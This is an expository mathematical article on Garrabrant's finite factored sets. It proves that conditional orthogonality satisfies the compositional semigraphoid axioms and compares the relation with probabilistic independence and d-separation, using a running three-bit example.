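# Conditional orthogonality in finite factored sets and the compositional semigraphoid axioms

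## The five axioms, factored sets and conditional orthogonality

A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds together with a system of coordinates, called factors, each of which can take any of its values regardless of the values of the others. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced these objects in 2021 as an alternative to Judea Pearl's causal graphs. In a causal graph, a rule called d-separation is used to work out which variables are irrelevant to each other given the values of some further variables. In a factored set, a relation called conditional orthogonality serves the same purpose.

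In a May 2021 talk, which MIRI published as the transcript *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant announced without proof that conditional orthogonality obeys five rules known as the compositional semigraphoid axioms. The proof appeared that September as Theorem 2 of Garrabrant's *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). In that paper, the theorem serves more as a check on the definition than as a tool. Garrabrant remarks that the paper's later results do not depend on the theory of semigraphoids, and that the resemblance to a well-studied structure is simply nice to have.

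### Irrelevance in probability and in graphs

The axioms are based on conditional independence in probability theory. X and Y are independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning Y does not change the probability of any value of X. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, write the condition as P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z), for all values x and y and every z of positive probability. For example, schoolchildren with larger shoes tend to spell better because they tend to be older, but among children of exactly the same age, shoe size should not help predict spelling.

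A causal graph is a directed acyclic graph in which each node represents a variable and each arrow represents a direct influence. "Acyclic" means that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. d-separation is a criterion for finding conditional independences from the paths between nodes, where a path may run with the arrows or against them. Knowing Z blocks the path in a chain, X → Z → Y, and in a common cause, X ← Z → Y, as age does in the spelling example. In a collider, X → Z ← Y, the path is blocked as long as one knows nothing about Z, and knowing Z opens it. For example, rain and a sprinkler may be independent, but someone who sees a wet lawn and then learns that the sprinkler was off will conclude that it probably rained.

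The general rule combines these cases. Given a set of known nodes, Pearl and colleagues call a path active if every collider on it is known or has a known node downstream, and every other node on it is unknown. The known nodes d-separate X from Y if no path between X and Y is active.

### The axioms

X ⊥ Y | Z means "X is irrelevant to Y given Z", and Y ∨ W is the variable that records the values of Y and W together. The five axioms are as follows.

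1. Symmetry: if X ⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥ X | Z. Irrelevance runs both ways.
2. Decomposition: if X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z. If a pair of facts is irrelevant to X, so is each fact in it.
3. Weak union: if X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z, then X ⊥ Y | (Z ∨ W). If a pair of facts is irrelevant to X, learning one of them does not make the other relevant.
4. Contraction: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y), then X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z. If Y is irrelevant to X, and W is irrelevant to X for someone who has also learned Y, then the two together are irrelevant.
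5. Composition: if X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | Z, then X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z. Two facts that are irrelevant to X separately are irrelevant to it jointly.

A relation that obeys the first four axioms is a semigraphoid. These four began as observations about probability. Dawid (1979) argued in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory* that a few simple properties of conditional independence supply a framework for much of statistical inference. Dawid combined decomposition, weak union and contraction into a single rule. As Boege (2025) states it in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, X is irrelevant to Y and W together exactly when it is irrelevant to Y, and also irrelevant to W once one knows Y. The idea that graphs share these laws with probability goes back to *Graphoids* by Pearl and Paz (1986). Their graphoids obey the four axioms and a further one,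 intersection, which is not among Garrabrant's five.

Pearl and colleagues consider weak union and contraction central to the system. Together, these two rules say that learning an irrelevant fact leaves all other relevance relations unchanged. They also report that Milan Studený refuted Pearl and Paz's conjecture that the four rules generate every law of probabilistic conditional independence. A relation can therefore satisfy all four rules and still violate other laws of conditional independence.

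Composition is the converse of decomposition, and *Unifying Markov Properties for Graphical Models* (2016) calls semigraphoids that satisfy it "compositional". Some probability distributions violate composition, which is why Garrabrant describes it in the talk as perhaps one of the least intuitive of the five axioms.

The axioms are usually stated for disjoint sets drawn from a fixed list of variables. Garrabrant's version drops the list and lets X, Y, Z and W be any variables, including functions of one another. Constantinou and Dawid (2015) had already stated similar rules for arbitrary variables in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*. They also showed that variation independence, a relation defined without probabilities, obeys the first four axioms. X is variation independent of Y given Z if, with Z held fixed, the value of Y does not restrict the values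 X can take. Conditional orthogonality is also defined without probabilities, but it is stricter, as the running example will show.

### Why start from worlds

Pearl's method takes a collection of variables and a joint probability distribution over them, and can often infer a causal order among the variables. Garrabrant thinks this inference depends heavily on how somebody has already divided the situation into variables, though most accounts credit it to the statistics. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason correctly from badly chosen variables. A better method of inference would be able to compare different choices of variables, which Pearl's cannot do because it takes the variables as input.

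Garrabrant starts with a bare set of worlds and treats every partition of it as a variable. A set of only eight worlds has 4,140 partitions. Many of these variables are functions of others. For example, given two yes-or-no variables, the partitions also include "both are yes", "exactly one is yes" and every other combination of the two. Pearl's approach, as the early chapters of his book *Causality* present it, lacks tools for inferring an order among variables related in this way, at least without data from interventions.

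In the talk, Garrabrant compares finite factored sets with Pearl's theory part by part. A factored set replaces the graph, and conditional orthogonality replaces d-separation. Of two simpler relations, "time" corresponds to a directed path between two nodes, and "orthogonality" to the absence of a common ancestor. All three relations are defined in terms of the history of a variable.

### Factored sets, history and time

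A partition of a set of worlds S divides it into nonempty parts that do not overlap and together cover S. We can think of a partition as a question about an unknown world, with one part for each answer. "Is the light on?" and "Is the light off?" are the same partition, since they divide S into the same parts and a partition does not label its parts. The common refinement X ∨ Y of two partitions X and Y is the partition in which two worlds share a part exactly when they share a part in both X and Y.

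A factorization of S is a set I of partitions of S, each with more than one part, such that however we choose one part from each partition, the chosen parts have exactly one world in common. The members of I are the factors, and S together with I is a factored set. The number of worlds is the product of the numbers of parts in the factors.

Three bits A, B and C give eight worlds, 000 to 111, where the digits are the values of A, B and C in that order. The partitions A, B and C are the factors, and choosing a value for each leaves exactly one world. For example, A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1 leaves only 101. We also use two other variables throughout. V = A xor B is 0 when A and B agree and 1 when they differ, and Q = V xor C compares V and C in the same way. The set {A, V, C} is also a factorization, since A and V together determine B, but {A, B, V} is not, because no world has A = 0, B = 0 and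 V = 1. By Garrabrant's count, a set of eight elements has 1,681 factorizations, so choosing A, B and C as the factors adds structure that the set of worlds alone does not contain.

The history of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine X. More exactly, it is the smallest J ⊆ I such that any two worlds that agree on every factor in J also agree on X. In the example:

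- h(A) = {A}, h(B) = {B} and h(C) = {C};
- h(V) = {A, B}, since flipping either bit changes V and flipping C does not;
- h(Q) = {A, B, C}.

Under the other factorization, {A, V, C}, it would be B that had the two-member history, {A, V}.

A smallest set of factors that determines X always exists, because the factors common to any two sets that determine X also determine X. To prove this, suppose J and K each determine X, and let s and t be two worlds that agree on the factors common to J and K. Let r be the hybrid world with the values of s on J and the values of t on every other factor, which exists because the factors vary freely. Then r agrees with s on all of J. It also agrees with t on all of K, since s and t agree on the common factors. X therefore takes the same value at r as at both s and t, so s and t agree on X. Repeated intersection then leaves a single smallest set. Garrabrant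 calls the function that builds such hybrids the chimera function.

Two variables X and Y are orthogonal, written X ⊥ Y, if their histories share no factor. A and B are orthogonal, and so are V and C. A and V are not orthogonal, because both histories contain A. They are still variation independent in the sense of Constantinou and Dawid, because all four combinations of their values occur among the eight worlds. Orthogonality is therefore a stronger condition than variation independence.

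X is before Y if h(X) ⊆ h(Y), and strictly before Y if the histories also differ. So A is strictly before V and V is strictly before Q, while C is before Q but neither before nor after V. Two different variables can each be before the other, as V and A ∨ B are, because they have the same history even though A ∨ B carries more information. In the talk, Garrabrant compares histories to the past light cones of physics, the regions from which a signal could have reached a given event. When one event precedes another, its light cone lies inside the other's. The definition doesn't involve a clock, so the word "time" needs some defence. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) defends it by arguing that if X is before Y and the values of the factors are revealed one at a time, in any order, the value of X is always determined no later than the value of Y.

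### Histories inside an event

The definition does not carry over directly when one learns that the true world lies in some event E, a subset of S, because there may be no smallest set of factors that determines X among the worlds of E. In the example, let E be the event V = 0, which contains the worlds 000, 001, 110 and 111. A and B agree throughout E, so {A} and {B} each determine A there. The two sets have no factor in common, and the empty set does not determine A, so there is no single smallest set. The hybrid argument fails because the hybrid can fall outside E. For example, taking A from 000 and the other two bits from 110 gives 010, where V = 1.

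Garrabrant's definition rules this out with a second clause. The conditional history h(X | E) is the smallest set of factors J that meets two conditions:

1. any two worlds in E that agree on every factor in J also agree on X;
2. for any two worlds s and t in E, the world with the values of s on J and the values of t on all the other factors is also in E.

When the second condition holds, Garrabrant and colleagues say that J disintegrates E. This means that E is the product of its projections onto J and onto the remaining factors, so one can test whether a world belongs to E by checking the two groups of coordinates separately. The condition does not involve X. If E is the whole of S, every set of factors satisfies the condition, and the conditional history reduces to the ordinary one.

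In the talk, Garrabrant declined to give an intuition for the second clause, but said that without it a smallest set might not exist, and that the definition would have to be justified by its consequences. Garrabrant and colleagues later gave a more direct reason, using two independent coin flips. If we condition on both coins landing the same way, the first coin still trivially determines its own result, but the coins become dependent, so the history of the first coin given this event should contain both.

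The event V = 0 is the same case with the bit C added. The set {A} determines A but does not disintegrate the event. A may be 0 or 1, and the pair B, C may have any of its four values, so combining them freely would give eight worlds, but the event has only four. The set {A, B} disintegrates the event because the pair A, B may be 00 or 11 and C may be either bit, which gives exactly those four worlds. Of the eight subsets of I, only the empty set, {C}, {A, B} and I itself disintegrate V = 0, and of those only {A, B} and I determine A. Hence h(A | V=0) = {A, B}. By the same reasoning, h(B | V=0) = {A, B} and h(C | V=0) = {C}.

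A and B are orthogonal unconditionally, but given V = 0 they have the same history. In causal graph terms, V is a collider. A and B jointly determine it, and conditioning on it makes them dependent. V does not depend on C, and C's history stays disjoint from those of A and B. Conditioning on V = 1 gives the same three histories.

Conditioning can also shrink a history. Q equals C when V = 0 and the opposite of C when V = 1, so conditioning on either value reduces the history of Q from all three factors to {C}. The histories of A and Q overlap, but they become disjoint after conditioning on V, just as conditioning on the middle variable of a chain blocks the dependence between its ends.

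### Conditional orthogonality

X and Y are conditionally orthogonal given Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if for every value z of Z the histories h(X | z) and h(Y | z) share no factor. Papers from 2024 onward call this relation structural independence. In the example, A ⊥ C | V, B ⊥ C | V and A ⊥ Q | V hold, but A ⊥ B | V fails.

A and B are orthogonal given Z only if they are orthogonal for every value of Z. For example, let Z record whether A and B are both 1. If they are, A and B are constants with empty histories, so they are orthogonal. If they are not, three of the four pairs of values remain. These three pairs are not the product of a range for A and a range for B, so both histories become {A, B}. A and B are therefore not orthogonal given Z.

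## Proving the five axioms

The proof of Theorem 2 uses three facts about conditional histories. The first is a rule for the history of two variables taken together, and the other two are lemmas about what happens to a history when one learns the value of another variable. Each axiom then follows in a few lines.

Garrabrant proves the five axioms with the chimera function, which combines two worlds s and t into a world that has the values of s on a set of factors J and the values of t on every other factor. Garrabrant and colleagues write events as products instead, which is usually easier to follow. For an event E, let E[J] be the set of combinations of values that the factors in J take in at least one world in E, and let I∖J be the set of factors outside J. Then J disintegrates E when E = E[J] × E[I∖J].

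We say that J generates X given E if J disintegrates E and determines X inside E. The conditional history h(X | E) is the smallest set that generates X given E, so we first have to show that a smallest one exists.

### Closure and the union rule

Suppose that J and K both disintegrate E. Together they cut I into four pieces: J ∩ K, K \ J, J \ K, and I \ (J ∪ K). E is the product of its projections onto these pieces. To prove this, take any worlds w₁, w₂, w₃, and w₄ in E, and let w be the world that agrees with them on the four pieces, in that order. Because J disintegrates E, the hybrid of w₁ and w₂ along J lies in E, as does the hybrid of w₃ and w₄ along J. The first hybrid agrees with w on K, and the second agrees with w outside K. So w is the hybrid of these two along K, and it lies in E because K disintegrates E. It follows that J ∩ K and J ∪ K both disintegrate E.

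Suppose that J and K also determine X inside E. Then J ∩ K determines X inside E too, by the same hybrid argument as for unconditional histories, because the hybrid along J of two worlds in E stays in E. Hence J ∩ K generates X given E. The full set I always generates X, so repeatedly intersecting generating sets gives a unique smallest one.

If J disintegrates E, so does I∖J, since the definition treats the two sides alike. Garrabrant shows that the smallest nonempty sets that disintegrate E partition I into blocks. The sets that disintegrate E are exactly the unions of these blocks. Inside E, each block acts as a single coordinate, and h(X | E) is the union of the blocks that affect X. For the event V = 0, the blocks are {A, B} and {C}. B belongs to h(A | V=0) because it is in the same block as A.

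One convenient property of unconditional histories is lost. If a set of factors determines X, so does any larger set, but adding a factor to a generating set can split a block. Given V = 0, for instance, {C} generates C and {A, C} does not. Unions of generating sets are still safe, and that is enough for the union rule:

h(X ∨ Y | E) = h(X | E) ∪ h(Y | E).

The history of X ∨ Y given E disintegrates E and determines both X and Y on E, so it generates each of them and contains both of their histories given E. Conversely, the union of those two histories disintegrates E, because each of them does, and it determines X and Y together on E. It therefore generates X ∨ Y and contains the history of X ∨ Y given E. For example, given V = 0, the history of A ∨ C is {A, B} ∪ {C}, which is all of I.

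### Lemma 1: learning an irrelevant value

"E, y" denotes the event that E holds and Y has the value y. If h(X | E) and h(Y | E) share no factor, then h(X | E, y) = h(X | E) for every value y that Y takes in E (Lemma 1).

Let J = h(X | E), so that E = E[J] × E[I∖J]. The history of Y lies outside J, so the factors in I∖J determine Y inside E. Conditioning on Y = y therefore removes combinations only from E[I∖J], which leaves the event F = E[J] × G, where G is the nonempty set of combinations in E[I∖J] that give Y the value y.

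The product shows that J disintegrates F, and J still determines X on F because F ⊆ E. So J generates X given F, which means that h(X | F) ⊆ J and the history of X cannot grow.

The history cannot shrink either. Let K = h(X | F), which we have shown is a subset of J. Since J is the smallest set that generates X given the larger event E, we only need to show that K also generates X given E.

- K disintegrates E. Choose some g in G, and let u and v be any two combinations in E[J]. Joining each of them to g gives two worlds in F. Since K disintegrates F, their hybrid along K is also in F, so the combination with the values of u on K and of v on the rest of J belongs to E[J]. The values on K therefore combine freely with those on the rest of J, and the values on J combine freely with those outside it.
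- K determines X inside E. Let s and t be worlds in E that agree on K. In both, replace the values outside J with g. The two new worlds lie in F and still agree on K, so they agree on X. The replacement changed nothing on J, and J determines X inside E, so neither world's value of X has changed. Hence s and t agree on X.

The lemma fails if the histories overlap. For example, the histories of A and V overlap, and learning that V = 0 enlarges the history of A to {A, B}. The proof fails at the step that writes the new event as a product, because V depends on A, so A cannot vary separately from the other bits once V is known. An overlap can also shrink a history, as when learning V shrinks the history of Q.

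### Lemma 2: learning two variables in turn

Lemma 2 gives a second formula for the history of two variables together:

h(X ∨ Y | E) = h(X | E) ∪ (the union of h(Y | E, x) over all values x that X takes in E).

The first step is to find the factors that X depends on. The second is to find, for each value of X, the factors that Y still depends on given that value. For X = V and Y = Q, the first step gives {A, B} and the second gives {C}, whether V is 0 or 1. The union of these sets is I, which is also what the union rule gives.

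To show that the left side contains the right, let H = h(X ∨ Y | E). By the union rule, H contains h(X | E). Now take two worlds s and t in E where X = x. Because H generates X ∨ Y given E, their hybrid along H lies in E and agrees with s on both X and Y, so X = x at the hybrid. H therefore disintegrates the event "E, x" and determines Y there, so it contains h(Y | E, x).

The other direction is harder. Suppose first that X takes exactly two values in E, x₀ and x₁. Let J = h(X | E), K₀ = h(Y | E, x₀) and K₁ = h(Y | E, x₁). (The formula for this case in Garrabrant's paper has h(Y | x₀) twice, but the second should be h(Y | x₁).) We have to show that J ∪ K₀ ∪ K₁ generates X ∨ Y given E, which means that for any two worlds s and t in E, their hybrid along J ∪ K₀ ∪ K₁ lies in E and agrees with s on X and Y.

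Suppose that X = x₀ at s; the other case is the same with the two values exchanged. We cannot simply copy the values of s on K₁ into t, because K₁ is only known to disintegrate the part of E where X = x₁, and s is not in that part. Garrabrant's solution is to borrow a world r from that part, make the copy there, and then come back:

1. In both s and t, replace the values on J with those of r. Call the results s′ and t′. Both lie in E, since J disintegrates E, and both have X = x₁, since they agree with r on J.
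2. Let p be the hybrid of s′ and t′ along K₁. Since K₁ disintegrates the part of E where X = x₁, p lies in that part.
3. In p, replace the values on J with those of s. The result, q, lies in E and has X = x₀.
4. Let w be the hybrid of s and q along K₀. Both s and q lie in the part of E where X = x₀, and K₀ generates Y there. So w also lies in that part and has the same value of Y as s.

The table shows which world each group of values comes from.

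| World | On J | On K₁ outside J | On K₀ outside J and K₁ | On all other factors | Value of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s′ | r | s | s | s | x₁ |
| t′ | r | t | t | t | x₁ |
| p | r | s | t | t | x₁ |
| q | s | s | t | t | x₀ |
| w | s | s | s | t | x₀ |

The last row is the hybrid of s and t along J ∪ K₀ ∪ K₁, and it agrees with s on both X and Y, as required.

If E is empty, every history is empty and there is nothing to prove. If X takes only one value in E, its history is empty and conditioning on that value leaves E unchanged, so both sides of the formula equal h(Y | E).

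When X has three or more values, Garrabrant splits it into yes-or-no variables X(x), one for each value x, indicating whether X = x. Let Y(x) equal Y when X = x and take a single separate value otherwise. Y(x) determines X(x), so the two-value case applies to this pair and gives h(Y(x) | E) = h(X(x) | E) ∪ h(Y | E, x). The worlds where X has another value add nothing, since Y(x) is constant there. By the union rule, the union of the histories of the variables Y(x) is h(X ∨ Y | E), and the union of the histories of the variables X(x) is h(X | E). Taking the union of the equations over all x therefore gives Lemma 2.

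Lemma 2 and the union rule together imply that any factor that enters the history of Y when one learns X already belongs to the history of X. For example, B enters the history of A when one learns V, and B is in h(V).

### Deriving the axioms

Each axiom is a claim about every value z of Z, so fix one such value and take Z = z as the event.

**Symmetry.** If h(X | z) shares no factor with h(Y | z), then h(Y | z) shares none with h(X | z).

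**Decomposition and composition.** By the union rule, h(Y ∨ W | z) = h(Y | z) ∪ h(W | z). The history h(X | z) is disjoint from this union if and only if it is disjoint from both h(Y | z) and h(W | z). The forward direction proves decomposition, and the converse proves composition.

**Weak union.** Assume X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z, and let z and w be values of Z and W that occur together. The history h(X | z) is disjoint from h(Y ∨ W | z), and so from h(W | z). By Lemma 1, h(X | z, w) = h(X | z). By Lemma 2, with W in the first position, h(Y | z, w) ⊆ h(Y ∨ W | z). So h(X | z, w) and h(Y | z, w) share no factor. This holds for every such z and w, so X ⊥ Y | (Z ∨ W).

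**Contraction.** Assume X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y). By Lemma 2, h(Y ∨ W | z) is the union of h(Y | z) and the sets h(W | z, y) for the values y that occur together with z. By the first assumption, h(X | z) is disjoint from h(Y | z), so Lemma 1 gives h(X | z) = h(X | z, y) for each such y. By the second assumption, h(X | z, y) is disjoint from h(W | z, y). So h(X | z) is disjoint from every set in the union, and X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z.

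Some values of Z and W never occur together. For instance, if Z = A ∨ B and W = V, the value A = 0, B = 0 rules out V = 1. Garrabrant's proof of weak union applies Lemma 1 to every value w, but the lemma's equation can fail for an impossible pair. In this example, h(C | A=0, B=0) = {C}, while the history of C given the empty event is empty. The slip is harmless because the parts of a partition are nonempty, so an impossible pair is not a value of Z ∨ W and doesn't need to be checked. In contraction, an impossible pair would only add an empty history to the union.

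Most of the difficulty is in proving contraction. The proof of weak union uses only the easy direction of each lemma, namely that the history of X does not grow and that h(Y ∨ W | z) contains h(Y | z, w). The proof of contraction uses the fact that the history of X does not shrink, along with the direction of Lemma 2 that required the borrowed world.

The three bits show both rules at work, with no conditioning at the start:

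- For weak union, start from C ⊥ (A ∨ V), which holds because the histories are {C} and {A, B}. The conclusion is C ⊥ A | V. Learning V does enlarge the history of A, but only by B, which was already in the history of A ∨ V and so cannot be in the history of C.
- For contraction, start from C ⊥ V and C ⊥ A | V. The histories in the first statement are {C} and {A, B}, and they are the same in the second for either value of V. By Lemma 2, the history of V ∨ A is {A, B} together with {A, B} for each value of V. So C ⊥ (V ∨ A).

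Although A and B are orthogonal, weak union cannot be used in the same way to conclude A ⊥ B | V. It requires A ⊥ (B ∨ V), which fails because A is in the history of V.

### Partitions in place of sets of variables

Garrabrant says Theorem 2 establishes "a slight modification" of the usual axioms for disjoint sets of variables. The modified axioms use partitions instead of sets and common refinement instead of union, and they drop the disjointness requirement.

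The usual version of the axioms, which concerns subsets of a finite list of variables, is a special case. For any such list on a factored set, each subset stands for the common refinement of its members. The union of two subsets then stands for the common refinement of their partitions, so every rule about subsets follows from Theorem 2. *Generating Graphoids from Generalised Conditional Probability* (2013) adds to the usual definition the requirement that everything be independent of the empty set. The other rules do not imply this, since a relation that never holds satisfies them all. Conditional orthogonality meets this requirement too, because the empty set stands for a constant, and a constant has an empty history inside every event.

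The modified rules also cover cases that the usual ones do not. Decomposition for sets of variables allows one to drop a variable from a set, and for partitions it also allows one to replace a variable with any function of it. If W determines Y, then Y ∨ W is the same partition as W, so X ⊥ W | Z implies X ⊥ Y | Z. For example, C ⊥ (A ∨ B) implies that C is orthogonal to V, to "A and B are both 1", and to every other function of the two bits. By weak union, C is also orthogonal to A ∨ B given any of these functions.

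Without the disjointness requirement, a variable can be orthogonal to itself. Garrabrant shows in Proposition 25 that X ⊥ X | Y holds exactly when Y determines X. A set of factors is disjoint from itself only if it is empty, so X ⊥ X | Y means that h(X | y) is empty for every value y. The empty set disintegrates every event, and it determines X inside an event only if X is constant there. So h(X | y) is empty for every y exactly when each value of Y fixes the value of X.

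In the example, A ⊥ A | (B ∨ V) holds because B and V together determine A, while A ⊥ A | V fails because A can still be 0 or 1 once V is known. With no conditioning, only constants are orthogonal to themselves. The conditional orthogonalities therefore determine which variables are functions of which others.

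## How the relation differs from probability and from causal graphs

Probabilistic independence, d-separation and conditional orthogonality all obey symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction. They differ on composition and intersection. Intersection, which Pearl and Paz's graphoids add to those four axioms, is the rule that if X ⊥ Y | (Z ∨ W) and X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y), then X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z. In words, if Y is irrelevant to X once Z and W are known, and W is irrelevant to X once Z and Y are known, then Y and W together are irrelevant to X once Z is known.

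Garrabrant and colleagues compare the three relations as follows, where "independence" means independence in one particular distribution.

| Axiom | Independence | d-separation | Conditional orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four semigraphoid axioms | yes | yes | yes |
| Composition | can fail | yes | yes |
| Intersection | can fail | yes | can fail |

By this count, orthogonality is closer to independence than d-separation is.

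### Composition

Suppose that A and B are independent fair bits and that V records whether they agree. Whatever A is, B is equally likely to agree with it or differ from it, so V is independent of A. For the same reason, V is independent of B. But A and B together determine V, so V is not independent of the pair, and composition fails. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the same situation with a message and a random string of bits. The xor of the two is independent of the message, but the xor and the random string together determine the message.

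Conditional orthogonality does not run into this problem because V is not orthogonal to A or to B in the first place.

The independence of V and A is an accident of the numbers. If P(B=1) = 0.6, then V = 1 has probability 0.6 when A = 0 and 0.4 when A = 1. In general, when A and B are independent,

P(A=0) · P(V=0) − P(A=0, V=0) = P(A=0) · P(A=1) · (P(B=1) − P(B=0)).

So if A can take both values, A and V are independent exactly when B is fair, and it makes no difference whether A is fair. (Garrabrant and colleagues bias the wrong coin in their version of this example. They make the first coin slightly unfair and conclude that it now depends on the xor, but the two remain independent as long as the second coin is fair.)

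Variation independence, which does not involve probabilities, also fails composition on the same variables, because V is variation independent of A and of B but not of the pair (A, B). Conditional orthogonality satisfies composition, so it differs from both of these older relations. It depends on whether two variables share a common factor, rather than on whether learning the value of one gives information about the other.

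### Intersection and functions of other variables

Q, V and the pair A ∨ B give a counterexample to intersection, with no other conditioning:

- Q ⊥ V | (A ∨ B) holds. A and B determine V, so the history of V is empty once they are known.
- Q ⊥ (A ∨ B) | V holds. Given either value of V, the history of Q is {C} and the history of A ∨ B is {A, B}.

Intersection would then give Q ⊥ (A ∨ B ∨ V). This is false, because the unconditional history of Q contains all three factors.

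The same variables are a counterexample to intersection for independence in a single distribution, as long as C is biased. For instance, if P(C=1) = 0.2, then Q = 1 has probability 0.2 when V = 0 and 0.8 when V = 1, so Q depends on V. If C is fair, Q happens to be independent of A and B, so the conclusion holds.

Intersection holds in any distribution that gives every combination of values a positive probability. A variable that is a function of others makes some combinations impossible, such as A = 0, B = 0 and V = 1, so a distribution that includes such a variable doesn't meet this condition.

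This is a problem for causal graphs, since d-separation obeys intersection in every graph. A graph is a perfect map of a distribution if its d-separations are exactly the independences of the distribution. Suppose a graph with nodes A, B, C, V and Q were a perfect map of a distribution in which C is biased and A and B can each take both values. The two premises in the example are independences, so they would be d-separations in the graph. By intersection, Q would then be d-separated from A, B and V together. But Q depends on V, so no such graph exists.

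The natural graph has arrows from A and B to V, and from V and C to Q. It implies no false independences, but it leaves out a true one. V is irrelevant to Q once A and B are known, but an arrow joins V to Q, so no set of known nodes d-separates them.

Garrabrant and colleagues argue this with a list of numbers, their mean, and a noisy measurement of the mean. They are interested in describing one system at several levels of detail. For example, the temperature of a gas is a function of its particles' energies, and a graph that contains both has the same difficulty.

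To repair d-separation for such cases, Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Identifying Independence in Bayesian Networks*, defined "D-separation", with a capital D, for networks in which some nodes are functions of their parents (the nodes with arrows into them). It treats such a node as known once all its parents are known. Garrabrant and colleagues claim that D-separation does not cover their example either, but they do not work through it. The example seems doubtful, because the mean is computed from its parents and D-separation would count it as known.

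The three bits are a clearer case. C and Q together determine V, so V is irrelevant to A once C and Q are known. D-separation does not capture this because its rules allow a node to be inferred from its parents, but not from its child and the child's other parent. A and V are joined by an arrow and neither counts as known, so they are not D-separated. The broader claim that D-separation is not enough is therefore right.

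### The fundamental theorem

The five axioms are weak enough that a relation that holds of every triple of variables satisfies them all, and intersection as well. The four semigraphoid axioms also hold for relations with quite different meanings. *A Bunched Logic for Conditional Independence* (2020) shows that they hold for join dependency in databases, the condition that a table can be split into two smaller tables and rebuilt by joining them. Theorem 2 therefore does not show that conditional orthogonality has anything to do with probability.

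Theorem 3 of Garrabrant's paper, the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, does show this. X ⊥ Y | Z holds if and only if X and Y are independent given Z in every product distribution, meaning every distribution under which all the factors are independent. Independence given Z is written as

P(x, z) · P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) · P(z)

for all values x, y and z, which avoids dividing by zero when z has probability zero.

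The proof turns events into polynomials. We introduce one unknown for each value of each factor, which for the three bits gives a₀, a₁, b₀, b₁, c₀ and c₁. Each world contributes the product of the unknowns for its values, and the characteristic polynomial of an event E, here written poly(E), is the sum over the worlds in E. For the event V = 0,

poly(V=0) = a₀b₀c₀ + a₀b₀c₁ + a₁b₁c₀ + a₁b₁c₁ = (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)(c₀ + c₁).

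If we replace the unknowns with the probabilities of the factors' values in a product distribution, we get the probability of E. The two polynomials on the right correspond to {A, B} and {C}, the blocks of the event V = 0. Garrabrant proves that the polynomial of every nonempty event splits into one irreducible polynomial (one that cannot be split further) for each block.

The theorem then follows in three steps.

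1. Orthogonality implies a polynomial identity. Suppose that X ⊥ Y | Z, and let J = h(X | z). The event Z = z is a product of what it allows on J and what it allows on the other factors. Adding X = x restricts only the part on J, and adding Y = y restricts only the other part. If the two parts have polynomials p and r, and the restricted parts have polynomials p′ and r′, then poly(z) = pr, poly(x, z) = p′r, poly(y, z) = pr′ and poly(x, y, z) = p′r′. Therefore poly(x, z) · poly(y, z) = poly(x, y, z) · poly(z), since both sides equal pp′rr′.
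2. The identity implies orthogonality. Suppose that the identity holds for all values but that h(X | z) and h(Y | z) share a factor for some z. This factor lies in some block K of the event Z = z. The irreducible polynomial of K divides poly(z), so it divides poly(x, z) · poly(y, z) for all x and y. An irreducible polynomial that divides a product divides one of the terms. It must therefore divide poly(x, z) for every x or poly(y, z) for every y, since otherwise we could choose an x and a y for which it divides neither. In the first case, learning X = x never restricts the values on K, so the factors outside K are enough to generate X, and K cannot be part of h(X | z). The second case rules K out of h(Y | z) in the same way. Either way there is a contradiction.
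3. The identity is equivalent to independence in every product distribution. Substituting probabilities into the identity gives independence. Conversely, suppose that independence holds in every product distribution. Any positive numbers substituted for the unknowns can be rescaled so that the numbers for each factor sum to 1, which turns them into a product distribution. The rescaling multiplies both sides of the identity by the same positive number, so the two sides are equal for all positive inputs. Two polynomials that agree on all positive inputs are the same polynomial.

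The identity fails for A ⊥ B | V because poly(A=0, V=0) and poly(B=0, V=0) both equal a₀b₀(c₀ + c₁), and a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ does not divide their product.

The third step also explains why the independence of A and V is accidental. When two variables are not orthogonal, the difference between the two sides of the identity is a nonzero polynomial for at least one choice of values. The variables can then be independent only in product distributions where that polynomial is zero, and these never fill a whole region of the space of product distributions. A and V are independent exactly when B is fair or A is constant.

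Matthias Mayer later characterized conditional histories in terms of probability, in a proof published in the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues. A factor is relevant to an event given E if changing that factor's distribution alone can change the event's probability given E. The history of X given E is the set of factors relevant to at least one value of X given E.

This better motivates the requirement that a history disintegrate the event. If A is fair, then P(A=0 | V=0) = P(B=0), so B is relevant to A given V = 0 and belongs in h(A | V=0).

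### Deriving four of the axioms from probability

The fundamental theorem gives a second, much shorter proof of most of Theorem 2. For example, if the two premises of contraction hold as orthogonalities, the corresponding independences hold in every product distribution. Contraction is a law of probability, so its conclusion also holds in every product distribution. By the fundamental theorem, the conclusion is then an orthogonality. Garrabrant and colleagues derive symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction this way. The argument is not circular, because the proof of the fundamental theorem does not use the axioms for orthogonality.

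Composition is not a law of probability. Its premises can hold in a distribution where its conclusion fails, as the fair bits show, so it cannot be proved by reasoning about each distribution separately. Garrabrant and colleagues instead prove it from the union rule, as Garrabrant did in 2021.

The short proof also covers more laws than the original one. It works for any law of the form "if these independences hold, then so does this one" that holds in all probability distributions. Studený showed that the four axioms do not generate every law of conditional independence. Conditional orthogonality also obeys the additional laws of this form, though Theorem 2 does not establish them.

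### Separoids

Dawid's *Separoids* (2001) dropped the disjointness requirement in an abstract definition twenty years before Garrabrant. As Constantinou and Dawid restate it, a separoid is a three-place relation on a collection of objects ordered by how much information they carry. Any two objects in the collection must have a join, such as the common refinement of two partitions. The relation must obey symmetry, decomposition, weak union, contraction, and the rule that X ⊥ Y | Y.

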